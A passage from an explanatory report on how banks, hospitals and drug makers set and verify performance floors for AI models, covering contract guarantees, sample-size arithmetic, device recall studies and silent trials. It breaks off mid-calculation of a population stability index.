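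The draft's condition that a critical model be static seems better justified than its condition that the model be deterministic. If the parameters are frozen, a factory can measure how much the output varies and expect the result to hold while the hardware, software and workload stay similar. If a supplier can replace the model without notice, earlier tests provide little evidence about the new version, even if both versions are repeatable. A factory that runs a model on its own servers can keep it frozen and also make it deterministic, though it will run somewhat slower. A factory that rents a model over the internet depends on the supplier for both.

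## Can a contract or a rule guarantee a minimum performance?

A performance floor is a minimum level of accuracy, speed or availability that a contract or rule requires. A company that rents a model depends on the supplier, so it will want the supplier's promises in writing. Suppliers readily promise availability, and some promise speed, but they rarely promise accuracy.

### What service contracts cover

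21Vianet, which runs Microsoft's Azure cloud in China, guarantees that its ready-made AI services will be available at least 99.9% of the time (*SLA for Cognitive Services*, 2025). That allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If the company misses the target, the customer may get a credit towards part of the monthly fee. Guarantees of speed are newer. Microsoft (2024) announced a 99% latency agreement for generating tokens with the OpenAI models it hosts.

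According to Redress Compliance, a consultancy that helps companies negotiate software contracts, Microsoft credits customers 10% of the month's charge for the hosted OpenAI models when availability falls below 99.9%. Microsoft partly covers slow answers, but only for customers who reserve capacity, and does not cover a drop in the quality of the answers.

These credits are small next to what a failure can cost. If the invented bank paid €20,000 a month for its fraud model and the service went down for three hours, the bank would get €2,000 back. At a million payments a day, about 125,000 would have gone through on the old rules alone.

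Availability is easy to promise because the supplier controls it and either side can measure it without checking the model's answers. Accuracy is harder to promise because it depends on the customer's data, and measuring it requires someone to establish the right answers. Suppliers of general language models therefore disclaim accuracy. ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' terms, quotes OpenAI's business terms as giving no guarantee "that customer content will be accurate". Anthropic warns in its terms that outputs may contain material errors even when their detail makes them look accurate.

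A bank that buys a product built on one of these models may get the same disclaimer through the vendor's contract. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software contracts in which the customer accepts Anthropic's terms and agrees to check factual statements independently.

The disclaimers are partly justified, because a supplier whose model writes poems, computer code and loan summaries can't say what "95% accurate" would mean until somebody defines the task and the test. Some contracts for narrower tasks do set a minimum accuracy. Microsoft's contract for online services, for example, includes service levels for virus detection, how much spam its filter stops and how many genuine emails it blocks by mistake.

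### A fraud company that pays for its mistakes

Riskified, which decides for online shops whether to accept an order, makes a much stronger promise than the language-model companies. According to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 20-F*), it reimburses the shop if an order it approved turns out to be fraudulent. It also commits to approving a minimum share of orders, usually higher than the share the shop approved on its own.

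Guaranteeing an approval rate while also paying for fraud is harder than doing either alone, because the company can't refuse every doubtful order to avoid fraud or accept every order to meet the approval rate. Suppose a shop gets 10,000 orders of €100 each, of which 100 are fraudulent, and the contract requires 95% approval. The company can refuse 500 orders. If those include 90 of the frauds, the other 10 cost it €1,000. With a 98% approval rate it could refuse only 200 orders, which might include just 75 of the frauds, and it would owe €2,500. Riskified's fee therefore depends on the approval rate it guarantees, as well as the shop's industry, region and past fraud.

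In 2025 Riskified reviewed $155 billion of orders. Chargebacks cost it 42% of what it billed, up from 40% the year before, mainly because of new customers. It still made a gross profit of $178 million on revenue of $345 million, but lost $28 million overall.

Performance varies from place to place here too, as Van Calster and colleagues would expect. Riskified admits that its models are sometimes less accurate for several quarters after it takes on large customers in a new industry or region. It still makes the promise and charges for the risk, but it guarantees an amount of money. The shop learns that total refusals stayed within the limit, but not how many good customers the model turned away.

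Few regulated uses would suit this kind of contract. Riskified's average approved order is under $200, and it spreads the risk over hundreds of shops and millions of orders. More than 90% of chargebacks arrive within 90 days, and shops generally have only six months to claim. A hospital may not learn for years that a model missed a tumor, and a credit on the next invoice would not help the patient.

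The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI performance since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The insurer tests the model, and the policy pays if performance later drops below an agreed level. If the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance of a drop that would cost the bank €2 million, it has to charge at least €200,000.

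Pricing a guarantee is harder when many customers use the same model. Riskified finds that large fraud attacks usually hit one shop or industry at a time, but a faulty update to a model that 50 banks use could affect all 50 on the same day.

European law mostly leaves the minimum performance level to the parties involved. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and their makers to state that level in the instructions. The EU's model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, updated in 2025, have an annex where the buyer and supplier fill in the accuracy levels, so the accuracy clause gives the buyer little protection if the annex is vague.

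### How many cases a floor on accuracy needs

Suppose the bank and its supplier agree that the fraud model must have a sensitivity of at least 95%, and the bank wants to be 95% confident of this before it signs. The bank then needs a test that a model with a true sensitivity of 95% or less would pass at most 5% of the time.

The simplest such test allows no misses. A model that catches each fraud with a probability of 0.95 has a 0.95^*n* chance of catching *n* frauds in a row. That chance first falls below 5% at 59 frauds, where it is 4.8%. If the bank allows one miss, it needs 93 frauds to get below 5%.

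But good models often fail too. A model with a true sensitivity of 97% catches 59 frauds in a row only about 17% of the time (0.97 to the power 59). The table shows how the supplier's chances improve with a larger test. The third column gives the number of cases somebody has to label if 1% of them are positive (actual frauds or patients who have the disease).

| Misses allowed | Positive cases needed | Labeled cases at 1% prevalence | Chance that a 97% model passes | Chance that a 99% model passes |
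| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 5,900 | 17% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 9,300 | 23% | 76% |
| 5 | 208 | 20,800 | 41% | 98% |
| 10 | 336 | 33,600 | 57% | Over 99% |

To give the 97% model an 80% chance of passing, the bank would need about 600 positive cases. Fraud is also much rarer than 1%. At the 0.068% rate for remote card payments, a bank would need about 87,000 payments to find even 59 frauds. A bank can collect that many payments in a morning, but a hospital that sees 50 patients a year with some condition would need more than a year to collect the 59 cases for the smallest test.

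The bank could reduce labeling by using known frauds from its files. But those are mostly frauds that its old rules flagged or its cardholders reported, and they may be easier to catch than the rest.

Many real pass marks ignore this uncertainty. *Building Deployment Gates for LLMs and AI Agents in Financial Services* (De Jesus, 2026) describes an automatic check that blocks a release if a language model scores below a preset mark. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet failed the check because it scored 81.3% on 150 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company accounts, and the pass mark for numerical accuracy was 85%.

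The margin of error on 150 questions is about 6 points either way. A model whose true accuracy was exactly 85% would score 81.3% or less about 13% of the time, and it would fail the check about half the time. A second run on 150 different questions could well have passed. Stopping the release was still sensible because, according to De Jesus, a wrong figure in a client's summary would be a reportable incident.

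The bank has reason to count the supplier's attempts. If the supplier submits five versions that each have a true sensitivity of 95%, there is about a 22% chance that at least one passes the 59-fraud test, assuming their results are independent. The bank may then install a model that passed by chance and believe it has 95% confidence in that model.

### A higher floor means more false alarms

A supplier can often meet a minimum sensitivity without improving the model by lowering the threshold at which it flags a payment, but the model then flags more genuine payments. The fraud model in the example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% at its current threshold. If the scores of frauds and of genuine payments each follow a bell curve with the same spread, those two figures determine its performance at other thresholds. This table shows the results for a million remote payments,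 of which 680 are frauds.

| Required sensitivity | Frauds caught | Genuine payments flagged | False alarms per fraud caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 578 | 5,100 | 9 |
| 90% | 612 | 10,000 | 16 |
| 95% | 646 | 24,800 | 38 |
| 97% | 660 | 42,100 | 64 |
| 99% | 673 | 99,900 | 148 |

Raising the minimum share of frauds caught from 90% to 95% catches 34 more frauds but flags nearly 15,000 more genuine payments, or more than 400 for each extra fraud. Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, but for most models false alarms will rise steeply as that minimum nears 100%, because the last few frauds look like ordinary payments.

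A contract that sets only a minimum sensitivity therefore encourages the supplier to send the bank's analysts too many flags. The bank needs a second limit, such as a maximum number of flags a day. Riskified's two promises and Microsoft's separate service levels for spam and for wrongly blocked email serve the same purpose.

### Europe's draft rules on pass marks

PIC/S's draft Annex 22 for medicines factories would bar models with variable output from critical uses. It also contains unusually detailed rules for acceptance criteria, or pass marks, which would apply, for example, to a camera model that replaces the people who inspect vials for defects.

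An expert on the process first describes the data the model will receive, including rare variations, and where useful divides it into subgroups such as the type of defect, the site or the equipment. The expert then defines the metrics and the pass marks, which can differ between subgroups. Someone must approve all this before acceptance testing starts, so that the factory can't set the pass marks to fit the results.

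The pass marks must also be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. According to Pharmaceutical Online, a factory can apply this rule only if it has measured how well its people do the job now. That measurement is also uncertain. If inspectors find 88 of 100 planted defects, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 93%.

The rule could also block a useful model. Suppose a camera catches more defects than the inspectors but rejects slightly more good vials. Under a strict reading of the rule, it fails on specificity, even though patients would be safer. The factory might fix this by moving the threshold, but only if the camera beats the inspectors on both measures at some threshold.

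The rules on test data are meant to prevent leakage. If a factory splits its test data from a larger pool, it must do so before training starts, and the people who develop the model must never have had access to the test portion. The factory must control access to the test data, log every access and change, and keep no copies elsewhere. It must also record how many times it has used the data, which would expose a supplier who kept testing versions until one passed. When the test objects are physical, such as vials, the final test generally can't include any that were used to train the model.

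PIC/S wants every subgroup to be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence" but gives no number. If a factory applied the 95% test above to each of five types of defect, it would need 295 defective vials, and the model would have to catch them all. A model that catches 99% of every type would pass all five tests only about 5% of the time, and one that catches 99.9% would pass about 74% of the time. A factory can make defective vials for the test, but a hospital testing a model for a rare disease has to find enough patients who have it.

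Two other provisions weaken the minimum. A factory that misses its pass mark must document, investigate and "fully justify" the failure, but the draft doesn't expressly forbid using the model afterwards. A factory may also test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it must then monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any manual task, and possibly have somebody review every output. Pharmaceutical Online's columnist, a compliance consultant, thinks this monitoring is harder than testing the model, because most teams have much more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

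EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of European medicines regulators, give early 2027 as the expected publication date for the annex.

### A device that had to meet preset targets

Medical device companies already set performance targets before a trial. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist. The developer had set targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity before running a trial with 900 people with diabetes at 10 American primary-care sites.

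Of the patients with a usable result, 198 had the disease, and the software detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly identified 556 of the 621 patients without the disease, a specificity of 89.5%. Both figures beat the targets, but the evidence is strong only for specificity. Software with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would detect 173 or more of 198 cases about a fifth of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that sensitivity was above 85% would have required either more patients with the disease or a better result.

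The trial is still better evidence than most benchmark scores. The FDA could judge the result against targets the developer had fixed in advance, and the patients came from the kind of clinic that would use the software.

### What a floor leaves out

In the IDx-DR trial, 33 patients had a reference diagnosis but got no result from the software. Any model that can decline to answer raises the question of how to count those cases. Suppose a vial-inspection model catches 92 of 100 defective vials, below the required 95%. The supplier then lets it mark 10 borderline vials as "undecided", including 6 that it used to miss. It now catches 88 of the 90 it decides on, or 98%, and people have to inspect the other 10. That may be a good arrangement, but the contract should limit the share of undecided cases.

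An overall floor can also hide poor performance on a subgroup. If 50 of 1,000 frauds involve gift cards, a model could catch only 20 of those and 940 of the rest and still catch 96% overall. Subgroup floors fix this only for the groups someone thought to list. The drug company whose risk-classification tool underrated faults at a packaging site now requires a formal change and an assessment before using the tool at any new site.

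A model that passes in January may be worse by June. The bank could write a monthly floor into the contract, but monthly figures are noisy. Suppose the model's true sensitivity stays at 90%, the floor is 85%, and the bank measures sensitivity on 100 frauds a month. The measured figure then has a 4% chance of falling below the floor in any one month, and about a 39% chance of doing so at least once in a year. A supplier that understands this will ask for a lower floor, perhaps 80%, or a higher price. Measuring each quarter on 300 frauds cuts the yearly risk of a false breach to about 1%, but the bank may then wait up to three months to learn of a real drop.

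The two sides also have to agree on who measures performance. Redress Compliance reports that most claims for service credits fail because the customer did not collect the data to prove the breach, even though those claims concern availability, which is simple to measure. If the guarantee covers accuracy, a supplier that counts the errors has a reason to be generous, and a customer that would receive a credit has a reason to be strict. A guaranteed minimum for fraud detection is also hard to verify because nobody may learn whether a refused payment was fraudulent.

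In health care, doctors sometimes supply the measurement as part of their work. In Chain of Thought's *What does it actually take to ship AI in a regulated industry?* (2026), Andreas Cleve, chief executive of Corti, which sells AI to health-care companies, describes the doctor's approval of each output as a label that the company gets for free. The label is useful only if the doctor reads the output carefully.

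Corti surveyed 2,000 early American users of AI note-taking tools, who reported spending an average of at least three hours a week checking and correcting the notes. A product could meet a minimum accuracy requirement for the final notes because doctors correct them.

Since suppliers seldom guarantee accuracy, buyers look for other protection. Redress Compliance advises customers to fix the model version they use and test any upgrade before accepting it, much as MasterControl does with its latency thresholds. Cleve, who has a product to sell, says a large American customer came to Corti partly because it followed European rules. He also finds that regulated buyers want to know how each component was tested, what it was trained on and why it changed. Documents that answer these questions let buyers check a supplier's claims, which a bare promise of 95% accuracy does not.

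The invented bank could reasonably ask its supplier for a minimum sensitivity of 85%, measured each quarter on a sample that both sides can inspect, with a limit on daily flags. It should also ask for the right to end the contract without penalty if the model misses the minimum twice. That right may be worth more than a service credit, because without it the bank would have to keep paying for a failing model while buying a replacement.

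## Does evidence gathered before release predict performance in use?

If a supplier won't promise a minimum accuracy, a bank or hospital has to judge the supplier's model largely by tests run before release. Regulators do much the same. Where researchers have measured a model both on old data and in live use, its live performance has ranged from complete failure to slightly better than on the old data.

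### What US regulators accept as evidence

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on models, with SR 26-2. Under the new guidance, if the theory behind a model is hard to judge, a bank can check the model's design, or "conceptual soundness", by looking at which inputs drive the output or by comparing the model with another one. When the bank compares outputs with real outcomes, which the guidance calls "outcomes analysis", it may use tests from the development stage, so it could do the whole comparison on old data. The guidance does not mention silent trials.

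How thoroughly a bank checks a model should depend on how much business relies on it and what the bank uses it for. A model that scores every card payment should get a thorough review, while a minor one may only need an entry in the bank's list of models and an occasional check. The same principles apply to a model the bank buys. The bank should learn what it can about the design and development data, then compare the model's outputs with the bank's own results. This comparison provides local evidence, though it can wait until the model is in use.

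Because the guidance is not binding, examiners will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents, so US banks currently get less official advice about language models than about boosted trees. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announces a forthcoming request for public comment on banks' use of generative AI and AI agents.

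Most medical AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The manufacturer does not have to run a prospective study, which enrolls patients and follows them forward in time. Software that marks lung nodules might be cleared for its similarity to a 2021 product, which was cleared for its similarity to a 2018 one, without any of the manufacturers having run a prospective study. New kinds of device, such as the IDx-DR eye software, go through a different process in which the manufacturer has to show directly that the device is safe and effective.

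### Recalls and clinical testing

If testing before clearance predicts performance in use, clinically tested devices should have fewer recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked this for 950 AI devices with FDA clearance. They counted a device as validated if the FDA's public summary reported a test on existing clinical data or a prospective trial. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times. About 60% of the recalls concerned diagnostic or measurement errors, which a clinical test might have caught.

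The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for devices with it, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 4.7. For example, if manufacturers recalled 4% of devices with reported validation, they would recall about 10% of those without it. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Such early recalls suggest many faults were present from the start and not caused by drift.

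Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices studied in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Not done | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Manufacturers recalled devices without a clinical study three times as often as devices with one, but hardware makes this comparison misleading. They recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment such as a scanner, and only 2.1% of the software-only ones. A scanner can overheat or break, and a clinical study of its software won't prevent that. Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and many other factors. For a typical radiology device with hardware, they estimated a first-year recall risk of 3.7% with a clinical study,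 4.9% without one and 5.4% where the information was missing. The hazard ratio for missing information was 1.39, with a range from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues still count it as an association because their threshold is an 80% probability of a higher risk, rather than the customary 95%.

The adjusted figure may be too low, however. The statistical method shrinks weak effects toward zero to avoid false findings. Ren and colleagues also adjusted for safety problems that users and manufacturers reported after release. If poor testing leads to such problems and the problems lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect of poor testing on recalls.

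Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so their estimate of 2.8 is probably too high. They found that companies listed on the stock market made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and they suggest that investors push these companies to launch quickly. Alternatively, large companies may find more faults because they sell to more hospitals and have more staff looking for them. The two studies drew largely on the same FDA list, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate samples.

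Both studies support the claim that devices with clinical evidence have somewhat fewer recalls. Neither can show that good test results predict good performance in use, because both recorded only whether a device had been clinically studied, not the results. A device with 70% sensitivity would have counted the same as one with 95%.

### Three devices out of 1,357

The count of three clinically evaluated devices that HealthDay reported comes from Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They looked at every AI device that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025, and could link only 34 to a trial registered on ClinicalTrials.gov. The main measure was accuracy or something similar in 28 of these trials, a process such as workflow in three, and a patient outcome such as death or stroke in three.

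This doesn't contradict the data of Ren and colleagues, in which 505 devices had a clinical study. Suppose a company tests its software on 300 scans and finds that it detects 92% of the fractures. This would count as a clinical study, but it wouldn't show whether patients recover better when their doctors use the software. A hospital choosing between products needs to know whether the software works, but it also needs evidence about recovery to know whether the software is worth buying.

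Three is probably an undercount. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, which would usually miss a trial that began after clearance. They also searched medical papers automatically, but did not look systematically for unregistered studies. They did not compare AI devices with devices that don't use AI, many of which go through the same process, so the count can't show that AI devices are tested less.

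They want manufacturers to run a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and a trial of at least 2,000 afterwards, though they admit that the version tested may be obsolete by the time the trial ends. Lee and colleagues suggest a clearance that expires unless the manufacturer confirms its results. This would let a device reach patients sooner but would rely more on evidence from live use.

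Buyers also learn less from published studies than the number of studies suggests. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 36 products that analyze images of the eye. Seven had no published evidence and eight had a single study. Of the 131 studies of the rest, only 38% were independent of the manufacturer and 27% reported the version of the software. If a study doesn't report the version, a hospital reading it can't tell whether it is buying the one the researchers tested.

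### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model is a well-known example of a medical model that did poorly outside its developer's tests. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2021 study in which Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model had passed internal benchmarks, but its AUC in the study was only 0.63. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised an alert on 18% of all stays. Alerts on a random 18% of stays would catch about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model, which caught 33%, was less than twice as good as chance.

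Epic revised the model in 2022 and 2023, so these figures do not describe the version hospitals run today. They still show that a hospital could not rely on the developer's own tests. Epic accepted part of the criticism when it decided to tune the model to each hospital's patients.

Some evidence suggests that tuning a model on local data helps. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of a model that predicts heavy bleeding after childbirth. On 87,662 deliveries from outside the original data, its AUC was only 0.60, but refitting it on local data raised that to 0.75. This supports the use of local evidence, since the same inputs were useful once the model was fitted to how they related to bleeding at the new hospitals. However, refitting also produced a different model from the one in the original paper.

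### Two silent trials

The system in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* uses a language model to read the notes of cancer patients in Boston and look for six side effects of immunotherapy. On 263 old notes, its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number closer to the lower of the two, was 0.92 for current side effects and 0.91 for past ones. When the system ran silently on 884 new notes from May to July 2025, the scores fell to 0.72 and 0.79.

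Some of the fall may come from the scoring. The 0.92 is the average of two scores, one for notes with the side effect and one for notes without it. Notes without it are easy to get right because most notes don't mention a given side effect. For example, scores of 0.85 with it and 0.99 without it would average 0.92. If the live figure covers only notes with a side effect, which the paper leaves unclear, it would be lower even if the system worked just as well. The live figure also pools results for how severe a side effect was, whether the doctor blamed the drug, and how sure the doctor was. Pooling alone can't explain the fall, because the old scores for each of these were also between 0.91 and 0.94.

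The researchers mostly attribute the difference in performance to the notes. The live notes, which included radiology reports, emergency records and discharge summaries, were written years later on different templates and covered a wider range of symptoms. The researchers had also written the system's instructions using notes on just one of the six side effects, lung inflammation. On the old notes, the system did as well on liver inflammation as on lung inflammation (0.96 for both), but worse on inflammation of the colon (0.87) and the heart muscle (0.86).

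The system's later trial with staff may have overstated its benefit. Seventeen people who collect data for clinical trials reviewed 20 notes, some with the system's suggestions and some without. The suggestions cut the median time per note from 7.1 to 4.0 minutes and raised the share of notes with every current severity grade right from 19% to 26%. But these notes came from the old collection, on which the system scored better than on live notes. On live notes its suggestions would be wrong more often, and a tired reviewer might accept some of the wrong ones.

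The accuracy of the children's heart-ward model at Great Ormond Street fell similarly. The model predicts on the first day whether a child will stay in hospital for more than three days. It was right for 88% of 302 past admissions and 78% of the 1,052 admissions in the silent trial. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* calls the trial results consistent with the earlier test, which is generous given the ten-point drop. About 73% of the past admissions were long stays, so predicting a long stay every time would have been right for about 73% of them.

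The model recognized 91% of long stays in the old data and 82% in live use. For short stays, it went from 79% to 70%, so a different mix of stays does not fully explain the drop in performance. One possible reason is that the live model had less information. The researchers trained it on everything recorded on a child's first day, but the live version made its prediction at admission. They also assumed that the hospital knew the diagnosis codes before the child arrived, because other hospitals refer most of its patients. If staff added some codes later, the old data would have included information not yet available at admission.

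Before the silent trial, another version of the model had beaten a panel of six doctors on 50 past cases. Nobody repeated that comparison on live patients, so it is unclear whether a model that is right 78% of the time would still beat them.

Published silent trials like these are still rare, and most of the 75 in the review described earlier measured only accuracy. *AI as an intervention* suggests also measuring an outcome close to the one that matters, which a silent trial can do without affecting anyone's care. In Boston, for example, the researchers could have counted the days between when the system first detected a side effect and when a doctor prescribed steroids. If there was usually no gap, the system would not have sped up treatment, however accurate it was.

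### A system that did better in use

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *ComplianceNLP*, report the opposite result. Their system reads new financial regulations, picks out what each one requires, and reports a gap when a bank's internal policies don't cover a requirement. On a benchmark of 423 pairs of requirements and policies from one financial institution, its average F1 score was 85.3 out of 100 at the threshold the institution later used. In live use there, the score was 91.7.

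Guo and colleagues think live regulations were easier because most real gaps involved explicitly worded requirements. This is plausible, since people who build benchmarks often deliberately include hard cases. But the live test was also easier to pass. The system ran alongside the institution's manual process from October 2025 to January 2026, and the analysts who judged its reports could see them, unlike in a silent trial.

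The system reported 1,243 gaps, and analysts confirmed 1,127 of them, for a precision of 90.7%. Over the four months, monthly precision rose from 88.2% to 92.4%, while the share of reports that analysts checked fully fell from 78% to 23%. The system may have improved, or the analysts may have grown used to agreeing with it, and the figures can't distinguish between these explanations. At first, about a third of the analysts accepted its output without checking it, but this fell to 12% after weekly exercises.

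The system's sensitivity figure is less likely to be inflated than its precision figure. The system caught 1,127 of 1,174 gaps, or 96%, and the manual process found the 47 it missed. This count leaves out any gap that both missed. Guo and colleagues calculate that if the manual process catches 90% of all gaps, the system's sensitivity is still 95.6%. That assumes people are as good at finding the gaps the system misses as they are at finding the rest, but people and the system may both struggle with the same obscure cross-references. If people found only half of the gaps the system missed, its sensitivity would still be about 92%.

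Guo and colleagues also had 12 analysts review 96 regulatory updates with and without the system. The average review time was 47 minutes without it and 12 minutes with it, but the analysts knew when they were using it, which may have made them work faster. In a stronger test, analysts would review a random sample of live cases without having seen the system's answers.

At a second bank in Europe, the system scored 84.1 without any changes and 86.3 after training on 50 local examples, compared with 87.7 on the main benchmark. The test had only 87 cases, so the improvement could be due to chance. The small initial drop still suggests that a model can perform well at a new site when much of its task is the same everywhere. Banks in Europe have different policies but follow the same European regulations, whereas patients differ from one hospital to another.

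### Why scores fall and when they hold

The table compares these results with the live tests described earlier. The measures differ, so the changes are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Measure | Change from old data to live use | Likely reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney scans, Toronto | AUC | −0.40 | Different file format |
| Immune side effects, Boston | F1 | −0.12 to −0.20 | Different notes, perhaps scoring |
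| Length of stay, London | Accuracy | −0.10 | Unclear, perhaps less information at admission |
| 12 laboratory-test models, Stanford | AUC | −0.05 on average | Late or mismatched inputs, drift |
| *C. difficile*, Michigan | AUC | −0.01 | Live data pipeline |
| Genetic test, Stanford | AUC | +0.01 | Inputs matched in advance, though few cases |
| Regulatory gaps, one financial institution | F1 | +0.06 | Clearer cases, perhaps lenient checking |

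Another likely cause is how researchers choose the model to release. In both Boston and London, they compared several models on the same test cases and took the best one into the silent trial. The best score is usually partly luck. Suppose ten models are each right 85% of the time, and a hospital tests them on 302 cases. By chance, their measured accuracies will vary by about 2 points around 85%, and the best of the ten will score about 88% on average if their errors are unrelated. Their errors usually overlap, which makes the effect smaller. On new patients, the chosen model will be right about 85% of the time, even though nothing about the patients or the data has changed. Researchers can avoid this overestimate by choosing the model on one set of cases and reporting its score on another.

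High scores on old data did not prevent later drops in performance. The Toronto, Boston and London models all scored about 0.9 before their silent trials and then had the largest drops, while the Michigan model started at 0.778 and barely changed. These are too few cases to show a pattern, but a near-perfect score can be a sign that the test was too easy or affected by data leakage.

Performance seems to hold best when the live inputs closely match the old ones. The genetic-test team had matched its inputs in advance. In the intensive-care bed study, the model that didn't use forms filled in late made better bed forecasts in live use. A narrow task and cases that change little from year to year also help, which may be why the compliance system did well.

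These results come from teams that chose to publish, so they can't show how often models fail in general. Striking failures and reassuring successes are easier to publish than small drops in performance, and companies may never publish their results. El Arab and colleagues found just 18 studies, but they excluded reports by companies and regulators. Most of the direct evidence from live use came from radiology and from rich countries.

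### Local evidence or live evidence?

A general score is a poor guide to how a model will perform at a particular hospital, as the researchers who trust only local evidence argue. The Epic and childbirth models both did badly on patients at new hospitals, and the childbirth model improved after local refitting. The second bank's result supports their view less strongly, because the compliance system lost only a few points there.

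But the models in Toronto, Boston and London failed, or at least did worse, in the same institutions that had developed them. The researchers had tested them on those hospitals' own patients, and the results still overstated how well the models would perform in use. The first step that Youssef and colleagues recommend, testing a model on a hospital's own past records, would therefore not have revealed the problem. Their second step, a silent trial, did reveal it by providing the evidence from live data that the hospitals lacked.

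This weakens the White House's view that hospitals and banks could safely move much faster, because that view depends on tests with old data being reliable. But it doesn't justify every delay. The London trial took six months, and the model's accuracy over the whole period was well below 88%, but about 100 admissions would probably have been enough to show a fall of 10 points, and the ward had more than that every month.

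### Can a small hospital or bank test a model itself?

A common objection to local testing is that small institutions can't do it. Kwong and colleagues think a silent trial needs enough patients, people who understand AI, somewhere to store the data and the model, and a senior clinician to secure funding and support. A rural hospital may lack all of these. US bank regulators partly accept the objection for small banks. SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC does not require community banks to validate their models every year.

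A test needs fewer cases to detect a larger problem. In its original test, the Toronto model wrongly flagged 31% of the kidneys that didn't need surgery. At that rate, the chance of wrongly flagging five such kidneys in a row is 0.31^5, or about 0.3%. A small hospital would therefore have suspected a problem after five patients and been nearly certain after ten. It would not have needed to wait for the outcomes, because a model that recommends surgery for every child is obviously broken.

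A 10-point fall in accuracy takes about 100 cases to detect, which is a few months' work for many small hospitals. A fall of 1 or 2 points takes thousands of cases, so no small hospital will detect it alone. But small falls do the least harm, and a small hospital still benefits greatly from checking even if it can detect only large ones.

Most of the cost of checking the system is staff time. Running the Boston system on all 884 notes cost about $18.50, but staff took 7.1 minutes to review a note by hand, so checking all of them would take about 105 hours. A smaller hospital could check 100 notes in about 12 hours, though it would also have to connect the system to its records, which can take far longer.

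Small institutions can also share the work. If ten hospitals that buy the same product each check 60 cases, the combined 600 are enough to measure its accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. Each hospital should still look at its own first few dozen results, because the average can hide a failure at one hospital that uses the wrong file format. A supplier could organize the checks, but someone else should grade the answers.

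A free software package from Bellibatlu and colleagues can help with some of the checks. It tests, among other things, whether a model's output changes when the same information is coded differently and how many decisions change when the threshold moves. On one set of diabetes records, moving the threshold changed up to 49% of decisions. Most of the package's tests return pass, fail or inconclusive, and a hospital with few patients is likely to get many inconclusive results. The package was inconclusive even on a survey of 4,096 people.

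A small bank that buys its fraud model from a supplier with hundreds of customers can ask the supplier for the results of its silent trials at banks of a similar size, including the trials that went badly. The bank can then run the model silently for a few weeks to check that the inputs arrive and the number of flags is about what the supplier predicted. This would show whether the model was working at all before the bank used it to refuse payments, though it wouldn't measure sensitivity precisely.

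## What a system in use can show about its own errors

Once the bank has switched the model on after the silent trial, its computers can record every input, score and response time, but not whether a score was right, because that depends on later events, such as a cardholder reporting a fraud or a borrower missing payments. Under SR 26-2, US banks are expected to keep monitoring their models, but they can count only the errors they find out about.

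### Outcomes that come too late

A lender that judges default after 12 months and replaces its credit model every six months never has 12-month results for the version it is using. If version A makes the decisions from January to June, the lender learns how those loans turned out between the following January and June. By then, version B has already been replaced and version C is making the decisions.

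A lender could replace its model less often, but the model would lose some accuracy if the lender's customers changed. The lender could also test each new version on old loans, but those loans went only to people whom earlier versions approved.

Most firms look for a proxy, an early sign that stands in for the real outcome. A lender might count borrowers who miss a payment in the first three months. Suppose that 400 of 10,000 borrowers default within the year, and 160 of them miss an early payment. Another 180 miss one because they forgot to set up a bank transfer, then pay normally, so the proxy is 340. If the lender starts sending text reminders and the forgetful group shrinks to 60, the proxy falls by 35% while defaults stay at 400. The lender can guard against this by comparing the proxy with the full results of older loans, though the comparison is always a year out of date. *Monitoring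 Machine Learning Systems in Production* lists the reliability of proxies among the unsolved problems.

Firms also watch for drift in the inputs or scores, which requires no outcomes at all. Lenders often use the population stability index. For each band of scores, the lender takes the old share of applicants *e* and the new share *a*, calculates (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*), and adds up the results. If 50% of applicants were low risk last year, 30% medium and 20% high, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%, the index is

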